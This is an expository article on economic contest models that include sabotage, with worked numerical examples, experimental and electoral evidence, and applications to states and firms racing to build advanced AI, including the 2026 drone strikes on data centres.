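# Contest models with sabotage and their application to AI rivalry

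## Contests, sabotage and the competitors in AI

In economics, a contest is a competition in which rivals spend money, time or effort to win a prize and can't recover what they spent, even if they win. Lawsuits, election campaigns, patent races, lobbying for a government licence and wars are all examples. Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying, from 1967 onwards, started the mathematical study of contests. In the 1980s economists began to include sabotage, where a competitor can damage a rival's performance as well as improve its own. The early models dealt with employees competing for a promotion, but the same reasoning now appears in arguments about whether companies or governments racing to build advanced AI would attack each other's projects by hacking them, bombing their data centres or cutting off their chip supply.

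### The parts of a contest

Corchón's *The theory of contests* lists five parts of a contest: the competitors, the actions open to them, the prize, the cost of each action, and a formula that turns everyone's actions into each competitor's chance of winning. This formula is called the contest success function, and many of a model's predictions depend on which one it uses.

Spending in a contest is sunk. A losing bidder at an ordinary auction keeps the money; a losing litigant still owes the lawyers. Each competitor must therefore weigh a certain cost against an uncertain gain. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, write the expected payoff in a form that most later models share:

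expected payoff = loser's prize + (chance of winning × prize gap) − cost of effort

The prize gap is the difference between what the winner gets and what a loser gets, so it equals the whole prize when losers get nothing. The formula also assumes risk neutrality, meaning that a competitor values a 50% chance of 100 as much as a certain 50. This is a reasonable approximation for a large firm with many projects, but it is much less plausible for a government that believes its survival is at stake.

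### The ratio form

Tullock's contest success function gives each competitor a chance equal to its share of the total effort:

pᵢ = eᵢ / (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

Here eᵢ is the effort of competitor i, and n is the number of competitors. A competitor that puts in 30 against a rival's 10 wins three times in four. If nobody makes any effort, each has an equal chance. This simple version is still the standard model in the field, and recent work such as *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025) uses it.

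To find what competitors will spend, suppose the prize is worth V to everyone, losers get nothing, and a unit of effort costs one unit of money. Write R for the combined effort of competitor i's rivals. One more unit of effort raises i's chance of winning by R/(eᵢ + R)², so i keeps spending until V × R/(eᵢ + R)² has fallen to 1, the price of that unit. If all n competitors are alike they all spend the same amount e, which makes R equal to (n − 1)e, and the condition reduces to

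e = V(n − 1)/n²

Each competitor wins with probability 1/n and nets V/n² on average. No competitor can do better by changing only its own strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical prize of 100.

| Competitors | Each spends | All spend together | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

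Two competitors for a prize of 100 together spend half its value. Both would be better off spending 5 each, since each would still win half the time and would net 45 on average. But the best reply to a rival who spends 5 is to spend about 17, which wins 78% of the time and nets 60 on average, so neither would keep spending only 5. As more competitors enter, each spends less, but their total spending rises towards 100, leaving almost no net gain for any of them.

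As a rival spends more, a competitor's best reply first rises and then falls. With the same prize of 100, the competitor should spend 17 against a rival's 5, 25 against 25, and only 16 against 64. Once the rival spends 100, it should give up. Sabotage moves competitors along this curve, so it can raise or lower a rival's effort.

A common refinement raises each effort to a power before calculating shares. With an exponent of one half, luck matters more relative to effort, and two equal competitors each spend 12.5 instead of 25.

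The ratio form assumes that if a competitor drops out, the relative odds of those who remain stay the same, which is questionable when competitors can attack each other. Corchón objects to this assumption with the example of a three-team football league. Team 1 reliably beats Team 2 over their two matches, but because of the results against Team 3, Teams 1 and 2 each win the title half the time. Without Team 3, Team 1 would always win. A strike that eliminates one of three AI developers could change the relative odds of the other two in the same way.

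### The rank-order form

The other standard form comes from the study of pay. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1979) wanted to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day they are promoted to president, even though their skill has not tripled. They proposed that the president's salary acts as a prize that motivates everyone lower down.

In their model a worker's output is the worker's own investment in skill plus a random element of luck. The worker with the larger output takes the high wage and the other takes the low one. The margin of victory makes no difference. Each worker invests up to the point where

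prize gap × g(0) = cost of the next unit of output

The term g(0) measures how likely the two workers' luck is to be so evenly matched that a little extra output decides the winner. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 for each worker. One more unit of output then raises the chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points, which is worth about 2.8 to the worker if the prize gap is 100. Doubling the standard deviation cuts both figures to about 1.4, so workers gain less from effort when luck matters more. However, Lazear and Rosen found that the model has a stable solution only if luck plays a large enough part.

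In the basic ratio form, a lead of 20 to 10 gives the leader a 67% chance of winning, while a lead of 110 to 100 gives only 52%. In the rank-order form with the luck just described, the leader's chance is 76% both times, because only the difference of 10 matters. Anyone modelling an AI race has to judge which form is more realistic without data from finished races. In the ratio form, a developer with a tenth of the leader's output has a one-in-eleven chance. That may be too high if computing power decides the race, and about right if the decisive step is an idea that anyone might have.

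### What counts as sabotage

Chowdhury and Gürtler define sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that reduces a rival's chance of winning. They credit Dye and Edward Lazear with bringing it into the economics of contests. Dye's *The Trouble with Tournaments* (1984) is a three-page critique of pay by relative performance. Lazear argued in a 1989 article that firms may do well to narrow pay gaps because of sabotage. In *Sabotage in Contests* (2013), Amegashie treats Lazear's article as the founding work.

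Sabotage differs from punishment and spite in its motive. A saboteur expects a material gain from the rival's setback. Someone who punishes a rule-breaker often expects no such gain and acts for the sake of the rule or of fairness, while a spiteful person destroys for pleasure. Sabotage is harder to distinguish from cheating, because one act can be both. An athlete who takes a banned drug cheats without sabotaging anybody, since the drug improves the athlete's own performance. But Chowdhury and Gürtler cite the claim that Sonny Liston, in a heavyweight title fight, put a substance on his gloves that irritated Muhammad Ali's eyes, which would have been both cheating and sabotage. Sabotage can also be legal, as negative campaign advertising usually is.

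These distinctions are harder to draw when the powerful make the rules. Burma's military rulers presented the house arrest of Aung San Suu Kyi as a punishment and kept her confined after her party won 59% of the vote in the 1990 election. Chowdhury and Gürtler class the detention as sabotage. If a government struck a rival's AI project and said it was enforcing a norm, there would be the same doubt about whether the strike was punishment or sabotage.

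### Three ways to model it

Amegashie distinguishes three ways to model sabotage. It can reduce the rival's output, which is how Lazear and most later authors treat it. It can raise the rival's cost of producing each unit. Or it can lower the value of the prize to the rival, who then has less reason to put in effort.

The three can have exactly the same effect for the saboteur. In Corchón's algebra for the ratio form with constant unit costs, a competitor's chance of winning depends on its unit cost divided by the value it places on the prize, so doubling the cost has the same effect as halving the value. Amegashie makes the same point but writes that a higher cost is equivalent to an "increase" in the rival's valuation, which must be a slip for "decrease".

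In the invented example below, A and B compete for a prize of 100. A sabotages B before either has spent anything, and each then chooses the level of effort that is best for it. The figures leave out the cost of the sabotage to A.

| Effect of A's sabotage | A's chance | A spends | B spends | A nets | B nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| B's output counts for half | 67% | 22.2 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
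| B's unit cost doubles | 67% | 22.2 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| Prize is worth half as much to B | 67% | 22.2 | 11.1 | 44.4 | 5.6 |

A gains because it wins more often and needs to spend less. It would pay up to 19.4 for any of the three.

The equivalence fails if the sabotage comes after both sides have spent. Suppose each has already spent its 25 and A then destroys half of what B has built. A's chance is again 67%, but A has had no opportunity to economise and nets 41.7, while B is left with 8.3. Raising B's unit cost at that stage would have no effect, because B has finished buying. Similarly, a ban on chip exports does little to a data centre that is already full of chips, but a missile can still do it great damage.

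### Competitors and prizes in AI

Models of the AI race differ on who the competitors are. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-seeking firms, but say their results might also apply to the United States and China. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model two states, reasoning that very few places have the computing power and talent to compete. The choice affects which kinds of sabotage are plausible. A company that wrecked a competitor's computers would risk prosecution and lawsuits at home. A state has little to fear from courts, but it has good reason to fear retaliation by the other state.

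Researchers agree even less about the prize. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe one extreme in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a "strategic monopoly" in which a state that alone controlled superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) might hold complete dominance over its rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise treats the race to artificial general intelligence as close to winner-takes-all. Roussel and colleagues let the winner's advantage vary from 0 to 1. At 0.7, the loser of a race that ends safely still gets 30% of what the winner gets. For an invented prize of 100, the gap is then 70, and two equal competitors in the ratio form spend 17.5 each, instead of the 25 they would spend if the loser got nothing.

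In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm earns a continuous flow of profit instead of competing for a single prize. That profit rises with the firm's own capability and falls with its rival's, and if both firms advance equally, both earn more. This looks more like the present AI industry than a winner-takes-all race does. The model does not include sabotage, but firms in it would still have a motive for it, because holding a rival back would raise a firm's profits even though there is no final winner.

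### Acts of sabotage, and a disputed case

The acts that matter for AI fall into three groups. Cyber disruption includes covert operations that degrade a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Kinetic attack is physical destruction by military means. Hendrycks and colleagues list both among the ways a state might stop a rival's project. Supply restriction, such as withholding advanced chips, works mainly by raising the rival's unit cost, because it must pay more for worse equipment or go without. Restriction counts as sabotage only if the aim is to hold a competitor back, and a government may also restrict chips for other reasons, such as keeping them from terrorists.

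Kinetic attacks on data centres have already happened. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and by September Amazon had given up on restoring the data at two of the three. In October Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of Yandex, the Russian technology group, within four days, and then others belonging to Sberbank and the social network VKontakte. According to *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage to a data centre.

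It is unclear whether Ukraine was sabotaging a competitor in AI. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes strikes that appeared to target Moscow's AI plans. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, calls the Yandex strikes retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. He expects them to have minimal effect on the global AI race, in which Russia was already years behind, but to set Russia back further because Yandex's supercomputers ran on American-designed chips that it cannot easily replace. The strikes and the restricted supply of chips therefore each make the other more damaging.

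Ukraine is trying to win the war, not a contest for AI supremacy. Within the war, its strikes are sabotage, perhaps with some punishment mixed in. They are strong evidence that data centres are easy to damage, but much weaker evidence that a country would bomb a rival's data centres to get ahead in AI.

### A contest without an organiser

In most contest models, an organiser first sets the prizes and rules, and the competitors then choose their efforts. An employer who finds staff undermining one another can shrink the bonus or dismiss the culprits. For AI firms within one country, the government can play a similar role through criminal law and competition policy.

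Rivalry between states has no contest designer. Chowdhury and Gürtler make this point about war in a footnote, noting that only the second stage of the contest remains. Nobody can then apply the standard remedies for sabotage, and any penalty has to come from the competitors themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, so sabotage itself would be the penalty.

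## When sabotage pays better than productive effort

A competitor that can either produce or sabotage should put each unit of money wherever it adds most to the chance of winning. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the point at which sabotage should stop:

gain in winning chance from a little more sabotage × prize gap = cost of that sabotage

A competitor gains from more sabotage as long as the left side is larger. The same rule applies to productive effort, so a competitor that uses both should divide its spending so that the last dollar spent on each raises its chance of winning by the same amount. If even the first dollar spent on sabotage would raise that chance by less than another dollar spent on effort, the competitor should not sabotage at all.

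### A two-player example

Take an invented contest between two equal competitors for a prize V, in which the loser gets nothing. Each chooses its productive effort e and its sabotage s without seeing the other's choice. Effort costs 1 per unit and sabotage costs c per unit. Competitor i's effective output, meaning what remains after its rival j's sabotage, is

eᵢ / (1 + sⱼ)

One unit of sabotage therefore halves the rival's output, and four units cut it to a fifth. Each competitor's chance of winning is its share of the total effective output, as in the ratio form.

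When the two are level, a little more effort raises the chance of winning at a rate of 1/(4e) per unit, and a little more sabotage raises it at a rate of 1/(4(1 + s)). Multiplying each rate by V and setting the result equal to the unit cost gives

e = V/4

s = V/(4c) − 1 if V is above 4c, and otherwise s = 0

The threshold exists because the ratio form depends only on the competitors' relative outputs. Raising effort from 2 units to 3 increases output by half, but raising it from 25 to 26 increases output by only 4%. The first unit of sabotage halves the rival's output regardless of the competitor's own effort. Effort is therefore the better choice while a competitor's effort is low, and sabotage becomes equally good once effort reaches c units. With c = 5, this happens at a prize of 20.

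| Prize | Effort | Units of sabotage | Cost of sabotage | Effective output | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 25 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 200 | 50 | 9 | 45 | 5 | 5 |

When the prize is 100, each competitor puts 25 into productive effort, just as it would without sabotage. It also puts 20 into sabotage, which cuts its rival's output from 25 to 5. Each still wins half the time, but its average net payoff falls from 25 to 5.

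Neither player can safely stop sabotaging, though. If B put its 25 into effort and nothing into sabotage, A's best reply would be to put about 19 into effort and 14 into sabotage. A would then win 74% of the time and net 41, while B would net less than 1.

Past the threshold, a larger prize raises spending but leaves effective output and each competitor's net gain at c, so the competitors together spend all of any increase in the prize. This happens because the best mix raises effort and sabotage together. A competitor that doubles its effort and halves what remains of its rival's output improves its odds fourfold. Sabotage thus makes a contest with the simple ratio form equivalent to a much fiercer one, in which effort has an exponent of two.

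Both sides would gain if sabotage cost more. If better defences or penalties raised the cost of a unit of sabotage from 5 to 10, each competitor would keep an effective output of 10 and net 10.

### Three meanings of "sabotage dominates"

The claim that sabotage will dominate an AI race could mean that it will take most of the budget, absorb every further unit of spending, or destroy most of what the competitors build. In the example, only the last is true. At a prize of 100, each competitor spends 45, of which 20, or 44%, goes to sabotage, and this share stays below half at any prize. When the prize rises by 4, each competitor adds 1 to effort and 1 to sabotage. But sabotage destroys 80% of output at a prize of 100, and more than half at any prize above 8c, which is 40 here.

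Rivals can therefore spend more on research than on attacks and still lose most of their research to sabotage. If attacks are expensive and do little damage, rivals can also spend more on attacks than on research and still keep most of their research.

### Amegashie's threshold

In *Productive versus destructive efforts in contests* (Amegashie, 2012), competitors first choose how much to sabotage and then how much productive effort to make. Up to a certain prize size, they do not sabotage, and their productive effort grows with the prize. Above that size, productive effort stays constant and only sabotage grows. In Lazear's model, by contrast, a larger prize raises both, so sabotage displaces only part of the additional effort.

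Sabotage in Amegashie's model raises the rival's unit cost, and a small change to the invented example is enough to reproduce his result. Suppose that s units of sabotage, still costing c each, raise the rival's cost per unit of effort from 1 to 1 + s. Once both unit costs are known, the contest is an ordinary one, and competitor i can expect to net

V × [(1 + sᵢ) / (2 + sᵢ + sⱼ)]²

before subtracting what it spent on sabotage. If the two are level, a little more sabotage raises this amount at a rate of V/(4(1 + s)) per unit. Each therefore sabotages until V/(4(1 + s)) equals c. But V/(4(1 + s)) is also the number of units of effort that each will go on to make, so effort stays at c units however large the prize becomes.

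With a prize of 100 and c = 5, each competitor spends 25 on 5 units of effort and 20 on sabotage, and nets 5. These amounts are the same as in the first example, and only the labelling differs. The first example treated the 25 as units of effort that were mostly destroyed, while this one treats it as the cost of 5 units at five times the normal price.

Amegashie's 2013 overview describes competitors beyond the threshold as investing only in sabotage. This is correct if investment is measured in units of effort, but not if it is measured in money. The same amount of productive effort costs more as the rival's sabotage increases, and in the version above half of each additional unit of spending still goes on productive effort. Anyone testing the prediction against company accounts or government budgets should therefore expect the amount of research to level off, but not the spending on it.

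Thresholds also appear in models of lawsuits. In *Litigation with adversarial efforts*, Baharad, Cohen and Nitzan let each party either strengthen its own case or undermine its opponent's. They found that litigants always do some undermining once the award is high enough.

### Models in which the prize makes no difference

*Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (Chen, 2003) models a rank-order contest in which a larger prize raises productive effort but can leave sabotage unchanged. *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) sets out the assumptions behind this result. A worker's output is ability times effort, minus the damage done by rivals, plus luck. The damage grows less than proportionally with the amount of sabotage. Effort and sabotage are equally tiring, so the burden on the worker depends only on their sum.

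The result follows from this pooled cost, because once a worker has decided how many hours to put in, the only remaining choice is how to divide them. Suppose, for example, that an hour of work adds one unit to the worker's own output, and that h hours of sabotage destroy 4√h units of the rival's. Each of the first four hours of sabotage destroys more than one unit, and each later hour destroys less. Each worker therefore sabotages for four hours, destroying eight units, and works for the rest of the time. A larger prize gives workers a reason to put in more hours but not to spend more of them on sabotage, because it makes winning more valuable whichever way they do it.

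Productive effort must also have constant returns. If the twentieth hour of productive work added less than the tenth, a larger prize would lead contestants to put in more hours, but each extra hour of productive work would add less, so some of the extra hours would go to sabotage. Amegashie's overview accordingly attributes Chen's result to an assumption of linearity, and Chowdhury and Gürtler call the assumptions about production and costs "very restrictive".

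In an appendix, Amegashie analyzes an even simpler model, which keeps the pooled cost but lets each unit of sabotage destroy exactly one unit of output. An hour of work and an hour of sabotage then change the winning margin equally, so the model determines their total but not how contestants divide it. That total is the same as it would be without sabotage, so each hour of sabotage replaces an hour of work.

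Sabotage can also be independent of the prize when its cost is separate from that of effort. In *Nice guys don't always finish last* (Klunover 2020), each unit of effort costs 1, while sabotage has its own, rising cost. Sabotage subtracts from the rival's output, which cannot fall below zero. The victim can replace a destroyed unit for 1, so at the margin a unit is worth exactly 1 to the victim, and destroying it is worth exactly 1 to the saboteur. Players therefore stop sabotaging when destroying one more unit would cost 1, whatever the prize. Klunover credits Konrad with noticing this in 2009.

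In Klunover's example, the prize is 80 and s units of sabotage cost s³/12. Each saboteur destroys two units of the rival's effort, at a total cost of about 0.67. When two saboteurs compete, each produces 22 units of effort, of which 20 survive. A competitor who refuses on principle to sabotage also produces 22 units and loses two, while the opposing saboteur produces 20 and loses none, so each wins half the time. Sabotage does little damage here, unlike in the first example, where it destroyed most of what both sides had built.

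### Fractions and fixed amounts

The table below doubles the prize from 100 to 200 under four sets of assumptions. All figures are invented except the sabotage cost in the second row, which is Klunover's. The third and fourth rows use the rank-order form, and each competitor's luck has a standard deviation of 10. In the third, a total of h hours of work and sabotage costs h²/10. In the fourth, e units of effort cost e²/10, s units of sabotage cost s², and each unit of sabotage destroys one unit of output. The units differ between rows, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

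| Assumptions | Sabotage | Share of output destroyed | Effective output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage divides output; constant unit costs | 4 → 9 | 80% → 90% | 5 → 5 |
| Sabotage subtracts; constant cost of effort, rising cost of sabotage (Klunover) | 2 → 2 | 7% → 4% | 25 → 50 |
| Sabotage subtracts, with diminishing returns; one pooled cost (Chen) | 4 → 4 | 79% → 33% | 2.1 → 16.2 |
| Sabotage subtracts; separate rising costs | 1.4 → 2.8 | 10% → 10% | 12.7 → 25.4 |

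A larger prize can therefore make sabotage more destructive, less destructive or no different, even when all the competitors are rational and want to win. Much depends on whether each act of sabotage destroys a fraction of the rival's output or a fixed amount. If it destroys a fraction, the damage grows with the rival's investment, and so with the prize. If it destroys a fixed amount, a rival can invest more so that the damage is a smaller share of its output, unless the attacks also become more numerous.

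Both kinds of damage are plausible in AI. A cyber attack that corrupts a training run may waste everything spent on it, so the loss grows with the size of the run. A missile that destroys one of ten equal data centres removes a tenth of the rival's computing power, but only a twentieth if the rival has built twenty. Applying the dividing formula to missiles implies that each missile does twice as much damage when there are twice as many data centres. That would be reasonable only if the rival were instead investing in a single, ever larger site.

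Contestants may also choose no sabotage at all when unit costs are as simple as those in the first example. In Chung's *Target Setting in Contests with Sabotage*, two unequal contestants first choose their targets, meaning the prize each will receive if it wins. A more ambitious target makes a contestant's own productive effort more expensive. Productive effort and sabotage both have constant unit costs, yet in equilibrium neither contestant sabotages the other. This model might suit firms that choose which product to aim for, but it suits a race for a single strategic prize much less well.

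### How to check a model

Doubling the prize, as in the table, is the quickest test of a model with sabotage. If either effective output or sabotage stays the same, the modeller should find out which assumption is responsible and ask whether anyone would defend it for AI. Replacing division with subtraction, or a pooled cost with separate ones, shows whether a conclusion still holds under different assumptions.

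Checking that the supposed equilibrium is actually an equilibrium is just as important. Setting marginal gains equal to marginal costs only produces a candidate, because a competitor might still do better with a very different choice. Suppose sabotage in the first example were stronger, so that effective output was e/(1 + s)². With a prize of 100 and c = 5, the marginal conditions give 25 units of effort and 9 units of sabotage, and the sabotage costs 45. Each competitor would then lose 20 on average. The candidate is not an equilibrium because either competitor would do better by giving up altogether, even though neither could gain from a small change.

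In models where sabotage subtracts from a rival's output, a competitor may be tempted to destroy all of it. With Klunover's cost functions and a prize of 12, the marginal conditions imply that each competitor makes five units of effort and nets about 0.3. But a competitor could destroy all five of its rival's units at a cost of 10.4, win with a token effort, and net about 1.6. Klunover shows that a large enough prize rules this out in the ratio form, because the rival then has too much output to destroy.

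A candidate solution can also fail against small changes in effort. In one candidate in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, the marginal condition holds, but a player's payoff is at a local minimum with respect to one kind of effort. The player would therefore gain by exerting slightly more or slightly less of it.

If each unit of A's effort counts for 20% more than a unit of B's in the first example, with a prize of 100 and c = 5, A wins 55% of the time and nets 10, while B nets 0.9. The two sabotage each other equally, but slightly less than evenly matched competitors would, because a change in relative output affects the chance of winning most when the contest is even.

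If A's advantage is 30%, B would lose 0.7 on average by following the marginal conditions and should quit. But once B has quit, A needs only a token effort, and B would then gain by coming back. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so the competitors would have to randomise. Münster likewise found, in an example with three or more contestants, that an equilibrium where everyone works and sabotages everyone else exists only if their abilities do not differ too much. A model of two identical AI developers may therefore be a poor guide to a race with a clear leader.

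In *Resource windfalls and political sabotage*, Lagziel, Lehrer and Raveh studied what happens when natural resource revenues make political office more valuable. Their model predicts more sabotage in campaigns when office is worth more, and evidence from 5.2 million political advertisements supports the prediction. This counts against applying Chen's or Klunover's independence result to election campaigns. It doesn't distinguish between Lazear's and Amegashie's models, because both predict that sabotage rises with the prize and they differ over productive effort. To test between them, a researcher would also need to measure productive effort, in units of work instead of money.

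People may also sabotage less than any of these models predict. Klunover cites a laboratory experiment in which sabotage was the equilibrium strategy, but only about half of the participants who could sabotage others did so. Governments and large firms may have fewer scruples than experimental subjects, but if a model assumes they have none, the level of sabotage it predicts is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

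## How many rivals there are and whom they attack

In a contest between two competitors, the saboteur gains whatever chance of winning its victim loses. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, pointed out that with three or more competitors, weakening one rival also helps the others, so the saboteur alone spends resources on the attack but shares the benefit. Konrad therefore called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. Productive effort, by contrast, helps only the competitor who makes it.

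### From two competitors to five

The first two-player example in the previous section extends easily. Suppose there are n equal competitors, each free to aim sabotage at any rival, and a competitor that receives S units in total keeps 1/(1 + S) of its output. If nobody has sabotaged yet, a little sabotage against one rival changes the chances of winning at these rates per unit:

target: −(n − 1)/n²

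every other competitor: +1/n²

With n competitors, the saboteur gains 1/(n − 1) of what the target loses, which is half with three competitors and a quarter with five. Sabotage starts only if its unit cost c is below V/n², where V is the prize. For a hypothetical prize of 100, this threshold is 25 with two competitors, 11.1 with three, 6.25 with four and 4 with five. If c is 5, sabotage is worthwhile with four competitors but not with five.

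| Competitors | Effort, each | Cost of sabotage, each | Share of output destroyed | Each nets | Each would net without sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 6.1 | 55% | 5 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 1.3 | 20% | 5 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 16 | 0 | 0% | 4 | 4 |

Here the first two entrants do not hurt those already competing, though new entrants usually do. As the field grows from two competitors to four, each wins less often, but what it saves on effort and sabotage exactly offsets the loss in expected winnings. Total spending falls from 90 to 80, whereas without sabotage it would rise from 50 to 75.

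With four competitors, the figures are stable if the attacks form a ring, with each competitor attacking the next. If each instead spread its sabotage evenly over its three rivals, any one competitor would do very slightly better by stopping its own sabotage.

The sharing problem also arises outside the ratio form. In Münster's rank-order model with n evenly placed contestants, destroying a unit of one rival's output is worth 1/(n − 1) as much to a contestant as producing an extra unit.

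### Attacks that hit every rival at once

Some acts of sabotage harm every rival at once. For example, a developer might cut off a supplier that all its rivals depend on but that it does not need itself. In the ratio form, the first unit of such sabotage is worth V(n − 1)/n², which is n − 1 times as much as the first unit aimed at one rival. With a prize of 100 and c = 5, it is still worthwhile with 18 competitors.

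*Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty* (Stäbler, 2024) models sabotage of this kind. Some free-riding remains in the model, because each competitor also benefits when the others attack one another. In the paper's experiment, sabotage fell as groups grew, but in groups of three to five it stayed above the predicted level. Stäbler suggests that people may enjoy winning more against a larger field, or may be spiteful, and doubts that sabotage is necessarily limited to small groups.

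The experiment is weak evidence against Konrad, whose argument is about attacks on particular rivals. The predicted level is also doubtful. With Stäbler's prize of 200 and three competitors, the formulas give each 44.4 units of effort and 21.7 of sabotage, for a net gain of 0.5. But a competitor that gave up sabotage and cut its effort to 12.6 would net 0.9, so the prediction is not an equilibrium. The finding that sabotage falls with group size is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on that prediction.

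Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008), in *How many winners are good to have?*, found that the size of a tournament had virtually no effect on behaviour, as their model had predicted. This is probably because sabotage in their experiment hit all rivals. In a rank-order contest, lowering every rival's output by one unit has the same effect as raising one's own by one unit. If luck is also spread evenly over a range of, say, 40 units, an extra unit adds about 2.5 percentage points to an evenly placed contestant's chance of winning, whether it has one rival or seven. The incentive to sabotage is then the same in a group of any size. If so, the result is compatible with Konrad's, because nobody in the experiment had to choose a single victim.

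### Evidence from elections

Negative campaigning offers a better test, because an attack advertisement usually has one target. *Negative Advertising and Political Competition*, by Gandhi, Iorio and Urban, examines United States primaries for governor and Congress between 2000 and 2008, because the number of candidates varies in primaries, while general elections nearly always come down to two. Advertisements in two-candidate races were more than twice as likely to be negative as those in larger races. Advertisements that only attacked an opponent almost disappeared in races with five or more candidates. The pattern persisted when Gandhi and colleagues controlled for the candidates' characteristics and excluded those with few votes. Modellers of AI rivalry should likewise count only the serious contenders, because a developer with almost no chance of winning gets almost none of the benefit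 when another is set back.

*Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, by Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, gives direct evidence that bystanders can gain from an attack, which the pattern in primaries does not. The evidence comes from a 2015 mayoral race in the Italian town of Cava de' Tirreni. One challenger's volunteers canvassed a third of the 55 precincts with a positive message and another third with an attack on the incumbent, and skipped the rest. The attack raised the vote share of the other main challenger, who had taken no part in it, by 3.7 percentage points.

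Konrad's mechanism may not be the reason, however. In a follow-up survey about a fictitious election, the attack barely hurt its target, and the bystander gained mainly because voters turned against the attacker. A state that openly bombed a competitor's data centre might suffer a similar backlash from allies and customers, which would give it a second reason to leave sabotage to others. A covert attack would avoid the backlash if it stayed secret, but bystanders would still share the benefit.

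### Why the strongest rival is the usual target

A saboteur with several rivals must also decide whom to attack. Suppose A, B and C have outputs of 50, 30 and 20 in the ratio form, and C can halve the output of one rival. Halving A's output raises C's chance of winning from 20% to 26.7%, while halving B's raises it only to 23.5%. The leader is the better target because halving its output removes 25 units rather than 15. If the attack destroyed a fixed 10 units instead, C would gain equally from either target, because its chance of winning depends on its rivals' total output and not on how that output is divided between them.

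In the rank-order form, the stronger rival is the better target even when sabotage would take the same amount from either rival. C must finish ahead of both A and B to win. C is more likely to be ahead of B already than ahead of A, the stronger rival, so a unit taken from A is more likely to decide the result. Münster proved this for most of the usual assumptions about luck, including that it follows a bell curve.

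The idea goes back to Martin Shubik's 1954 analysis of a duel between three people, in which the worst shot may have the best chance of surviving. Suppose A hits 80% of the time, B 60% and C 40%, and all three fire at once, each at the more dangerous of the other two, so A aims at B, while B and C aim at A. After one round, A has a 24% chance of being alive and B a 20% chance, while C is certain to be alive.

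Sabotage can therefore cancel out differences in ability. Münster's example has three contestants whose costs rise with the square of their effort and of their sabotage. One contestant has lower costs than the other two, but all three win equally often as long as the others' costs are no more than 1.6 times as high. Beyond that point, the two weaker contestants direct all their sabotage at the strongest, who still has an advantage. Chen also found that abler contestants attract more attacks and may not have the best chance of promotion. But in Chen's model, contestants attract more attacks when their productive ability is high relative to their ability to sabotage, so the most productive contestant is not always the main target.

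The most able contestants may then prefer not to compete. When everyone in Münster's model wins equally often, abler contestants still work more. Each unit of work is less of a burden to them, but unless the burden rises very steeply with effort, the extra work outweighs that advantage. An abler contestant then gets a lower net payoff than a weaker one, and the contest may be certain to select one of the least able. This adverse selection happens only if the most able have something better to do, because anyone can enter, make no effort and lose nothing. A gifted employee can take another job, and an AI company can concentrate on a less contested market, but a government that fears a rival's superintelligence can't escape the consequences by leaving the race.

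Only some of the evidence on targets is about this mechanism. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that in judo, lower-ranked fighters use more illegitimate blocking tactics, and higher-ranked opponents face more of them. But a judo match has only two contestants, so neither fighter chooses between targets. A theory tested on German football fits better. In that theory, weaker sides gain less from productive effort and so turn to sabotage. Laboratory contests in which players attacked whoever led before the final round are closer to the three-way case.

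### Weak links, easy victims and future opponents

Contests between teams can reverse the choice of target. *A Note on Sabotage in Collective Tournaments* (Gürtler, 2005) finds that when each team has one abler and one less able member, opponents direct all their sabotage at the less able one. Suppose the two contribute 5 and 2 units of effort, and the team's output is the sum of the square roots of their contributions plus a multiple of their product. Taking one unit from the stronger member lowers the sum of the square roots by 0.24 and the product by 2, while taking one from the weaker member lowers them by 0.41 and 5. The weaker member's last unit is worth more to the team, both because that member contributes less and because the stronger colleague's work depends on it.

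A national AI programme resembles such a team if it needs chips, electricity and skilled staff together. An attacker would then target whichever is scarcest. If a country has several laboratories working separately on the same problem and only the best result counts, crippling the weaker ones achieves little.

Münster also found that contestants who are easier to sabotage are less likely to win, and that when two contestants are equally productive, rivals attack the more vulnerable one more. In the example with outputs of 50, 30 and 20, suppose A protects its facilities so well that an attack that would halve B's output would cut A's by only a quarter. C's chance of winning would then rise to 22.9% if it attacked A and 23.5% if it attacked B, so B, the second-placed competitor, becomes the better target.

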